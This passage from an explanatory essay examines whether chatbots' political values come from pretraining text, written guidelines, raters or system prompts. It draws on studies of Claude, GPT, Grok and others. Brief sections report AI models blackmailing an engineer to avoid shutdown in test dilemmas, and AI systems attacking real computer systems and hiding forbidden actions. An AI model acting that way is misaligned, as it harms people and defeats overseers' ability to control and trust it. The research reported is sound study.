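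If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). The effective cutoff was 0.723, so this statement would narrowly miss inclusion in the constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but a statement needed the support of at least 72.3 percent of each group to reach the cutoff.

The researchers reworded the winning statements as instructions for choosing between answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on this Public constitution and another on the Standard constitution, which Anthropic was using for its Claude models. The two models had the same pretraining data, human ratings of helpfulness, prompts and settings.

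About half the ideas in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also mostly described behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's focused more on behaviour to avoid.

The Public model showed less social bias than the Standard model on all nine kinds tested, with a comparatively large drop for disability. The test gave the models too little information to answer a question, then checked whether they fell back on a stereotype. The public's emphasis on accessibility should have reduced disability bias in particular, so the constitution is a plausible cause.

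On OpinionQA, which measures how closely a model's answers match the opinions of different groups, the Public model scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the Standard model for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. But the researchers found no measurable change in which groups the model resembled more than others. They attribute the lower scores to the Public model more often declining to give a subjective opinion, probably because of the principles on impartiality.

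This result supports part of the guidelines view, because the two models learned from the same human ratings and the one with more rules about impartiality took sides less often. The rules apparently made the model more reticent without moving it left or right, which also fits the distinction between neutrality and opinion.

The unchanged lean is harder to interpret. It may have come from the pretraining text or the helpfulness ratings, which both models shared. But the public's constitution was also a weak test of whether rules can change a model's politics, because the cutoff removed statements that divided the two opinion groups and left little that would move the model left or right. If one group had wanted the chatbot to put national interests first and the other had objected, neither position would have become a principle.

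The training prompts also limited the rules' influence. Both models were trained on the same harmful prompts, and Huang and colleagues suggest that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better. A principle about objectivity, for example, affects training only when one reply to a prompt is more objective than the other.

The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained at length why scientists think it was real, and the Standard model refused to answer. The Public model was thus more likely to discuss controversial questions that evidence can settle, although it declined political ones more often. It would presumably give the current immigration rate but not say whether immigration should stop. Prompts written for this purpose illustrate what the rules may have done,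 but they may not show how the models typically differ.

In ordinary conversations, people could hardly tell the two models apart. The largest gap in their ratings was 22 Elo points, which means the higher-rated model would win about 53 percent of comparisons.

Huang and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, both with the same random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). They did not train a second Standard model on a different seed, so their results don't show how much bias varies with the seed alone. The lower bias on all nine measures is therefore weaker evidence of the constitution's effect than it looks.

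The researchers also did not directly measure whether the models followed their constitutions. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a few general principles about the good of humanity produced fairly harmless assistants, while specific principles gave finer control. A general commitment to humanity would probably not settle a question as specific as whether a model should take a side on immigration.

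Principles can also conflict. Huang and colleagues added each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model. Anthropic later found that when a specification does not resolve these conflicts, methods like constitutional AI often receive mixed training signals. It tested models on scenarios that forced them to trade off values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in use, and found many cases in which models behaved differently.

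### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's 2025 public-input survey also tested how a model interprets written rules. OpenAI recruited participants in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. The participants did not read the Model Spec. Each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the choices. OpenAI generated three of the answers to represent different realistic opinions about how to reply, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants could therefore express disagreements about values more easily than raters who compare two similar answers.

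OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time on average. If agreement means ranking a pair of answers in the same order, guessing would have produced 50 percent. Agreement was high on honesty and objectivity. People and the model disagreed mostly about the limits of acceptable speech, including political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

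The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Spec itself matches public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how the model read the Spec. Some of the agreement could come from that training rather than from the rules. Having the same model rank the answers without seeing the Spec would help separate the two effects.

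OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model proposed revisions to the Spec based on the rankings. After an internal review, the company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Changes to instructions high in the Spec's order of authority were less likely to be adopted. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the revisions included changes to the guidelines on generating political content.

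The reviewers also considered risks that the survey could not measure, such as whether looser rules would allow large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. The public had some influence over the written rules, but the company chose the prompts, a model interpreted the Spec, and staff made the final decision. The survey involved no retraining, so it can't show whether the revised rules changed any model's expressed values.

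### Training on the constitution itself

In the 2022 method, the constitution's principles appeared in the instructions to the models that criticised and judged the assistant's replies. The assistant learned from the results, so it never had to learn the constitution itself. Anthropic now also trains Claude on text about the constitution, which has become a broader description of the character the company wants Claude to have and why.

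Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this approach on older Claude models. They had a model write documents that resembled ordinary pretraining text. Some discussed the constitution, and others were fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. The researchers trained a base model on these documents, then on a small set of general conversations so that it could act as an assistant.

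Researchers tested a model in invented dilemmas, such as one where an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment with smaller models, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

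Another dataset contained conversations in which users asked for advice on ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted the replies and then rewrote them to follow the relevant part of the constitution as closely as possible. Models trained on the rewritten replies misbehaved in about 1 percent of the test dilemmas, compared with 19 percent for models trained on the first drafts. The best explanation is that the rewritten replies applied the written principles more carefully, since Claude wrote both sets and a change of author can't explain the gap.

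This is good evidence that a developer can influence behaviour through a written constitution without asking people to compare answers. But the experiments concerned blackmail, sabotage and similar misconduct, and Anthropic's raters and most of the public would presumably agree with the constitution about those. Kutasov and colleagues also did not train models on rival constitutions. Their results therefore do not show that rewriting a principle about a contested political value would change a model's position on it.

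The method complicates the argument about pretraining. If a developer adds its own documents at an early stage, a leaning that the base model shows before any training on demonstrations or preferences can't be assumed to come from the web. It could come from the developer's written principles, even though it entered the model through text that looks like the rest of the pretraining data.

Kutasov and colleagues still think pretraining caused much of the original misbehaviour. In their view, Claude's safety training was mostly ordinary chat, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AI systems from sources such as science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If political opinions work the same way, a model may follow its developer's rules on familiar questions about immigration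 and revert to the leanings of its pretraining text on unusual ones.

Models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. A survey of a model's values might therefore produce different results depending on the phrasing, even if the model has learned its constitution well.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic about this kind of training. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, he says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Training on written principles did not prevent these incidents,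 whatever their cause.

The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods generalised much better than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people in the test after Anthropic trained it on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training scenarios. Similarly, a model trained to follow a rule about political balance using direct questions about abortion or immigration might pass a test made of such questions and still take sides when a user asks it to edit a speech.

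### Whose judgment an AI rater stands in for

If an AI rater consistently judged answers as one part of the public would, replacing people with it would amount to hiring raters from that group. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash for this pattern. The models rated the toxicity, offensiveness or politeness of texts from four datasets that people had also rated. All four datasets recorded those people's gender and education, and three recorded their race. The researchers used three wordings of each instruction and collected about 75,000 labels.

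The models did not favour any group consistently. They agreed more often with white raters about offensiveness and politeness, but more often with non-white raters in one of the two toxicity datasets. They agreed with college-educated raters less often about offensiveness but more often about politeness. Disagreement among the human raters was a much better predictor than demographics of whether the models agreed with a rater.

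The differences between groups were also small. Brown and colleagues express them as probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 appears to mean no difference. If so, the largest difference corresponds to about 22 percent higher odds of agreeing with one group than with another. Ali and colleagues found gaps of similar size between groups of human raters. If the groups judge most texts alike, a model can't agree much more with one than with another.

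This weakens the idea that AI feedback simply copies the judgments of one group, such as white graduates. It provides little evidence about political opinions, because the study did not compare liberals with conservatives and none of the tasks involved choosing a policy. A model could match men's and women's ratings of email politeness equally well and still rate one side's arguments about immigration higher.

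The three models usually favoured the same groups within each dataset. Brown and colleagues suggest that the texts, the tasks or the mix of human raters caused this. Models from different companies may also have learned similar standards. If so, a developer who used several of them as raters would get less variety than they might expect from the number of models.

In constitutional AI, one feedback model can judge every pair of responses, so its quirks don't cancel out as those of many raters can. Bai and colleagues found that drawing from 16 principles made the reward model more reliable than using a single principle, but they varied only the principles and kept the same feedback model.

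In Coyne's terms, an AI rater best fits the role of extension, standing in for the designers. A model's answers might also be evidence of what a community finds offensive, if researchers checked them against that community's views. But a model can't have the authority Coyne gives a representative group, because it is not a member of the public. The Americans who voted on the Public constitution have a better claim to that authority, but they chose only the principles, and the feedback model's outputs determined how those principles were applied.

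The feedback model therefore has to do the interpretation that Razeghi thinks every general principle needs. In one principle, Bai and colleagues told the feedback model to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. People disagree about what such a person would say about immigration, and the principle does not settle it. The feedback model has to rely on what it learned from people's writing and, if it has been through RLHF, from their ratings.

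## How chatbots from different developers compare on political and cultural values

Someone has to interpret general principles, and developers don't all start from the same ones. OpenAI told its raters not to favour any political group, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told its raters to look out for "woke ideology". If written policy decides a model's values, chatbots from companies with different policies should answer political questions differently, but if the values come from web text that all developers share, the chatbots should give similar answers.

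Finding that chatbots express similar or different values would not settle the dispute. Most large developers promise political neutrality, so similar chatbots could come from similar policies or from demonstrations that one company copied from another's model. When chatbots differ, their developers usually differ in much more than policy. Comparisons are most useful where a company's policy is public and unusual enough to support a specific prediction.

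### How alike the models are

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant read 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four replies to each. The researchers prepared three of the replies, two expressing opposite values and one balanced, and the fourth was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3. In the paper's example, a user is struggling with a loss, and one reply offers the comfort of faith while another says that healing takes time.

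The researchers scored the choices on two dimensions that social scientists use to compare cultures. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second runs from a concern with economic and physical security ("survival") to individual self-expression. In every country, people's scores centred on the balanced replies and spread widely in all directions. When the models wrote their own replies to the same requests in English, almost all were secular and self-expressive. Only 41 percent of the human scores were at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest model scores.

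The design exaggerates how much people vary because each participant saw only about 14 requests related to these dimensions, roughly seven for each, while each model's score averaged over all 42. If everyone had identical tastes and picked each prepared reply a third of the time, about a quarter of people would still score below 0.35 or above 0.65 on the scale from 0 to 1 by chance. But chance can't explain why the models all fall to one side.

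This shared leaning is what one would expect if the values came from shared web text. Some of the models also moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. A company's policy presumably doesn't change with the language, which suggests that the shift comes from the text available in Hindi or from tuning that carries over poorly to Hindi.

The similarity also matters for preference data, since raters can only reward replies they are shown. When the researchers sampled four replies from one model in the usual way, at least one reply expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time on average. Asking a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60 percent, so the models could write traditional replies but seldom did by default. Developers who collect preference data in the usual way may therefore end up with similar models even if they hire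 very different raters.

### Differences by region and language

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models from different parts of the world to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in whichever of six languages each model supported. In a new conversation, each model then read its own description and judged what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The models never had to state a political opinion, so rules against taking sides were less likely to apply.

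The researchers tagged each person with political positions, such as support for the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags. The largest difference among these averages, which accounted for 54.7 percent of the variance, ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell towards the progressive end, while answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian fell towards the conservative end.

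The developer's region also mattered. American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models writing in Chinese, which mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison varies both developer and language, so it is better evidence of the gap's size than of its cause.

Among the American models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok 1.5 were furthest apart. Gemini rated people associated with inclusivity and sustainability more highly, while Grok rated people associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority relatively favourably. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini, which is a reason to doubt that Musk's policies explain the difference. This grouping also doesn't follow from the companies' public statements.

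Buyl and colleagues write that they did not aim to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. The paper's title makes a stronger claim. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so Gemini and Grok might have written equally positive descriptions of an environmental activist but rated them differently. Using a single judge for all 19 models would have ruled this out.

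### One specification, different behaviour

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, went looking for disagreement. This is the study of value trade-offs mentioned earlier. In one scenario, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. The researchers tested five models from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. An automated grader scored how far each reply favoured each of the two values at stake, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour). For a request $x$ and a set of models $M$, the disagreement is

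$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\big(\{r_i^v\}_{i \in M}\big)$$

where $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$ on value $v$, and SD is the standard deviation. If half of the models score 6 on a value and the other half score 3, the disagreement is 1.5, which the researchers used as their threshold. They found substantial disagreement in more than 70,000 of over 300,000 scenarios.

Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. The researchers say these patterns could come from the pretraining data, the alignment data or the companies' specifications. But models from the same company did not clearly cluster on "social equity and justice", the category closest to politics.

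The researchers treat all five OpenAI models as trained to follow the same written policy, the Model Spec, yet the five disagreed strongly with one another in more than 26,000 scenarios. The researchers attribute this to contradictions and gaps in the Spec, and the three models they used to judge compliance also interpreted it differently (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42). Even when the five agreed, their responses did not always match the Spec. All of them refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Spec, models should present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Its rules about factual accuracy may have favored refusal.

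Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most outlier replies, meaning replies far from those of at least nine of the other eleven models. This rule put Grok at a disadvantage because it was the only xAI model tested. A habit shared by all five Claude models could never count as an outlier, since each would differ from only seven others. Gemini was also its company's only model and stood out less, so Grok probably was unusual, though not always in the direction Musk would have wanted. For example, when an undecided voter demanded a one-sided recommendation, Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris.

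### Six chatbots before the Swedish election

In the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since.

The researchers took 97 policy proposals from online voter guides and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, from *IssueBench* (2025), a large collection of realistic prompts about political issues. Every combination had neutral, positive and negative versions, so each model received 24,717 prompts, all in Swedish. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the replies on a scale from "only pro" to "only con". The researchers sent each prompt separately through a programming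 interface, so the system prompts of the companies' own apps should not have affected the answers.

The table covers the neutral prompts. For each model, the middle columns show the number of proposals, out of 107, on which at least half of the model's replies were of the kind named in the column heading. The last column compares the order in which the models favoured the proposals.

| Model | Balanced text | Only arguments in favour | Average correlation with the other five |
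|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 0.79 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 0.63 |

OpenAI's model ranked the proposals much as most of the other models did but expressed its positions far less strongly. A rule against taking sides should have this effect, and the public's constitution in Anthropic's earlier experiment seems to have had the same effect. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had very similar profiles although they come from three countries, which is consistent with training on similar web text. But some of this similarity is unsurprising, since almost everyone would more readily support a gender-equal society than nuclear weapons on Swedish soil.

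Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender. The next table gives average positions on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour).

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Deport foreign nationals immediately, even for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
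| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

The neutral prompts may not have been very neutral, since the researchers' example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Grok wrote one-sided text more readily than the other models, and most of the proposals in the table have a conservative wording, so part of its apparent conservatism may come from following the prompt. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) also found that Grok 4 was the most effective model at writing news summaries with a requested political slant, while other models' summaries were often more centrist than requested. Following the prompt can't explain Grok's answers about a third legal gender, however, because there it tended to argue against the proposal.

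All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. The measure also favours parties with mild positions. Voter guides score a party's positions as ±1 or ±2, never 0, so a model with no opinions would be closest to the party with the fewest strong ones.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) found a similar division in English. It scored eight models in role-played conversations from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal), and seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much across the 20 scenarios that the average is indistinguishable from zero. The base and tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen scored almost the same, 25.7 and 26.1, which suggests that Qwen leaned liberal before tuning. Bladon and Bent, however, found a large pro-China shift between base and chat versions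 from the same family. Tuning may have changed what Qwen writes about China's disputes and left its other politics mostly unchanged. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found a similar pattern in DeepSeek, which agrees with the left-leaning majority on economic and social questions and differs mainly on geopolitics.

Models from developers with different policies can also express similar cultural values. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) audited how strongly models favour individualism over collectivism. Claude and GPT-5.4 scored almost identically (Cohen's d of 0.02), and Gemini scored lower. The paper connects Claude's individualism with the emphasis on personal autonomy in Anthropic's constitution. That explanation is doubtful, because GPT-5.4 was just as individualist and was not trained on that constitution.

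### What xAI told its tutors

xAI makes a good test of the guidelines view because its instructions pulled against the usual leaning of chatbots. The company calls its raters tutors. In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* described internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. A training document told tutors to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" and gave them ten principles for rating replies, including "be unbiased", "uphold freedom of speech" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge".

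Many developers could accept those principles, but the worked examples were more political. In one, Grok answered a question about the American "border crisis" by listing government actions, such as hiring border agents and reducing the backlog of asylum cases. The document labeled this a violation because it implied that the government was doing enough and ignored its critics. In another, Grok answered that racism against white people is possible and added that racism is often systemic. The document labeled that a violation too, on the grounds that the "yes" should have remained "a hard yes".

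An OpenAI rater who followed the rule about describing different viewpoints might well have preferred the longer answer about racism. Both companies promised neutrality, so readers would have to look at the examples to predict how their models should differ.

The document left tutors some discretion. Grok was not supposed to impose an opinion that confirmed or denied a user's bias, or to claim that both sides have merit "when, in fact, they do not". Tutors had to decide which immigration debates fell under the second rule, and their politics could easily affect that decision. One worker believed that xAI's training process for tutors filtered out people with left-leaning beliefs. If so, xAI chose raters whose opinions already matched its rules, which creates the same problem as OpenAI's screening of the InstructGPT raters.

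In July 2025, at least several months after xAI had started using the document, Musk was still complaining that Grok was too "woke". This counts against the simplest version of the guidelines view, under which the instructions alone should have moved Grok to the right. xAI's written instructions to raters were more openly political than those of any other large developer, but they had not produced the model Musk wanted. They may still have had some effect, since outsiders don't know how much of the tutors' work went into training or how much weight it carried.

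### Grok before and after changes to its system prompt

A company can also change a chatbot's answers with a new system prompt, which takes effect at once and requires no further training.

xAI's prompts caused trouble several times in 2025. In February, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, an xAI co-founder said that an employee had changed the prompt without approval. In July the company changed the prompt itself, and one update told Grok to "be politically incorrect", as eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* recounts. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

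FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes results from The New York Times, which put questions from an ideology survey to Grok and compared its answers over time. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly those about the government or the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, in the same week, which could explain some of these shifts unless the newspaper tested the same model throughout.

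eWeek reports that Grok's answer about the greatest risk changed overnight to low fertility rates, a favourite theme of Musk's. This looks very much like the result of a prompt, because tutors could hardly have rated new replies and xAI retrained the model on them in that time.

For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

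Prompts can't easily explain the Swedish results, because the researchers sent requests outside xAI's own app. Grok 4.3's answers about migration therefore probably reflect its training. Grok 1.5 resembled Claude and GPT-4o in 2024, so Grok's trained values seem to have moved right on some issues, although the two tests are too different to measure by how much. The tutors' instructions may eventually have caused this shift, but a change in the tutors or the training text could equally explain it.

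### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

In October 2025 OpenAI published its own test, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each ranging from heated liberal to heated conservative wording. On the border, one version asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" and another complains that it "is being invaded". The replies receive a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better, based on five kinds of bias:

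- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Heated liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than heated conservative ones did. The Model Spec doesn't call for that asymmetry, so it must come from another part of training, or from the questions if the liberal ones were more provocative.

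GPT-5 thinking graded the replies, including its own, using instructions OpenAI based on the Model Spec. The test therefore measures compliance with OpenAI's policy as an OpenAI model applies it. The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show signs of political bias. This figure depends heavily on how rarely people discuss politics. If, hypothetically, one reply in a thousand were political, 0.01 percent of all replies would be 10 percent of the political ones.

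Anthropic followed in November with a test that includes its competitors. It consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*. One prompt in a pair might ask for an argument that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other for an argument that it weakens healthcare. A model counts as even-handed if it answers both with similar depth and engagement. The test also measures how often a model acknowledges opposing perspectives and how often it refuses. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4.

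Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading and did not rank itself first, which is some reassurance. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts, and Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* reports correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 between the two graders across the three measures. The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a vague reply that only called an issue complex, or a pair of replies in which one side got the better argument, where Claude did not. So even with a short definition of fairness, the scores depend on which model applies it.

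Grok's high score shows why a test of this kind can miss a political leaning. A model that writes equally good essays for and against deportation on request is even-handed by Anthropic's definition, but it may still favour deportation when a user doesn't specify a side, as Grok 4.3 did in the Swedish study. When instructed to argue for or against a proposal in that study, Grok complied more than 90 percent of the time in either direction.

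Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. These scores can't be credited to training alone, because Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally and also repeats that instruction in the system prompt of every conversation on Claude.ai.

Both companies had commercial reasons to publish. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) treats President Trump's July 2025 order on ideological neutrality as a compliance risk for developers. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and neutral. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued contract instructions and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order gives American developers a reason to write similar policies, so if their chatbots become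 more alike, shared web text will not be the only explanation.

### Why these comparisons can't isolate guidelines

The gap between Grok and Claude cannot be confidently attributed to guidelines, because xAI and Anthropic also differ in other ways. PolitiFact notes that xAI trains Grok partly on posts from X, the social network that Musk owns. Musk also asked X users for facts that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", though CBS News points out that nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used them. The two companies also hire different raters and write different system prompts. Developers differ in their training languages too, and the individualism audit suggests that Gemini's pretraining in more than 200 languages may explain its lower score.

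Testing chatbots from more companies would not show whether guidelines or raters cause their political leanings, because the possible causes tend to change together. An owner who wants a less progressive chatbot can rewrite the guidelines, hire sympathetic raters, select different training text and edit the system prompt, all in the same year. A Chinese developer that has to satisfy Chinese regulators will probably also use more Chinese text and more Chinese raters. Any of these could produce the same leaning, and most companies publish too little for outsiders to separate their effects.

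Comparing models from one company leaves fewer differences that could explain a gap in their values. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, GPT 5.6 was the furthest left in one ranking of models, on both economic and social issues, while GPT-4o was among the most moderate. OpenAI had a rule against taking sides when it trained both, so the rule can't explain the gap unless the two models learned it differently. OpenAI also changed its training data and methods between the two models.

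## How experiments can separate the sources

Researchers can change one factor and keep the others the same if they train models themselves instead of comparing finished chatbots such as Grok and Claude. They also need to test combinations of changes, because the effect of one factor may depend on another. For example, raters' politics might matter a great deal under loose instructions but hardly at all under strict ones.

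### Crossing base models, guidelines and rater pools

In a factorial design, researchers test every combination of the factors they want to compare. The smallest version for this dispute has two base models, two sets of guidelines and two rater pools, giving eight combinations, or cells. One set of guidelines could be as detailed as Röttger and colleagues' rules on hate speech, and the other a bare question such as "Which reply is better?" One pool would be liberal and the other conservative. Every cell would use the same prompts, demonstrations, replies for raters to compare and training settings.

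Researchers can randomly assign guidelines to raters, but not political views. If the pool of conservative raters is also older, a gap between the pools may come from age rather than politics, so the pools should match on traits such as age and education. Each rater should work under only one set of guidelines, because a rater who switches might keep applying the first.

The design needs only four groups of raters because both base models can be trained on the same ratings. The drawback is that both models then learn from the same replies, whereas developers usually have raters compare replies from the model being trained.

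In each cell, the researchers train several models that differ only in their random seed. They then score each model, for example by the percentage of its answers that lean left, out of those that take a side. The score of one model is a sum:

$$Y_{bgps} = \mu + B_b + G_g + P_p + (BG)_{bg} + (BP)_{bp} + (GP)_{gp} + (BGP)_{bgp} + \varepsilon_{bgps}$$

Here $b$, $g$, $p$ and $s$ stand for the base model, guidelines, rater pool and seed, and $\mu$ is the average over all cells. The main effects $B$, $G$ and $P$ are the average difference each factor makes. The terms in brackets are interactions, so $(GP)$ is how much the effect of the pool depends on the guidelines. The noise term $\varepsilon$ is the difference between one model and the average for its cell.

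If guidelines determine a model's values, changing the rater pool should make almost no difference when the guidelines are detailed. If raters' own views determine them, changing the pool should matter even then. If the values come from pretraining, the two base models should still differ in the values they express, whichever raters and guidelines are used.

The design does not vary the demonstrations, although they changed stances more than ordinary preference data usually did in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments. Testing two sets of demonstrations would double the number of cells to 16. Researchers without the budget for that can use one set, but they will learn the effects of raters and guidelines only for models that started from it.

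### An invented example

Suppose the experiment gives the following percentages of left-leaning answers. All of them are invented.

| | Liberal pool | Conservative pool | Pool effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A, detailed guidelines | 52 | 50 | 2 |
| Base A, bare guidelines | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Base B, detailed guidelines | 58 | 56 | 2 |
| Base B, bare guidelines | 66 | 54 | 12 |

The average score is 55.5. Base A is 3 points below it and base B is 3 points above. Detailed guidelines lower the score by 1.5 points on average, and bare ones raise it by 1.5. A liberal pool raises it by 3.5, and a conservative pool lowers it by 3.5. The interaction between guidelines and pool adds or subtracts 2.5, and the other interactions are zero. For base A with bare guidelines and a liberal pool, the score is 55.5 − 3 + 1.5 + 3.5 + 2.5 = 60, as in the table.

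The guidelines have the smallest main effect, but they determine whether the rater pool matters. Their effect also depends on the raters, since switching from bare to detailed guidelines lowers the score by 8 points with liberal raters and raises it by 2 with conservative ones. A team that hired only conservative raters would conclude that guidelines hardly affect a model's politics.

The share of the model's politics attributed to the raters depends on which guidelines the experiment includes. Statisticians usually calculate such shares by squaring the effects and dividing each square by their total. In this example, the rater pool accounts for 41 percent of the variation between cells. With the same raters, its share would have been 10 percent if the researchers had used only detailed guidelines and 80 percent if they had used only bare ones.

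The share also depends on how widely the researchers vary each factor. If they replaced base B with a model 12 points above base A instead of 6, the pool's share would fall from 41 to 22 percent, even though its effect in points would stay the same. Choosing pools of moderates, whose views are closer together, would also make raters look less important.

Such shares differ widely between real datasets. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) analyses 139,184 harmfulness ratings by 4,075 raters. Lasting differences between raters account for about as much of the variation as differences between the items. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), which analyses labels on tweets, differences between the tweets account for about six times as much variation as differences between the annotators.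 Neither ratio can be generalized to other datasets, because raters account for a larger share of the variation when the texts are very similar than when they range from harmless to outrageous.

The choice of scale can also create an apparent interaction between the ratings and the starting model. According to the formula for preference optimization, a reward advantage of 1 (with $\beta = 1$) moves one model from 50 to 73 percent but another only from 90 to 96 percent. These shifts differ in percentage points but are identical in log-odds. Researchers should therefore check that any interaction they report appears on both scales, particularly when scores are close to 0 or 100 percent.

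### How many models to train

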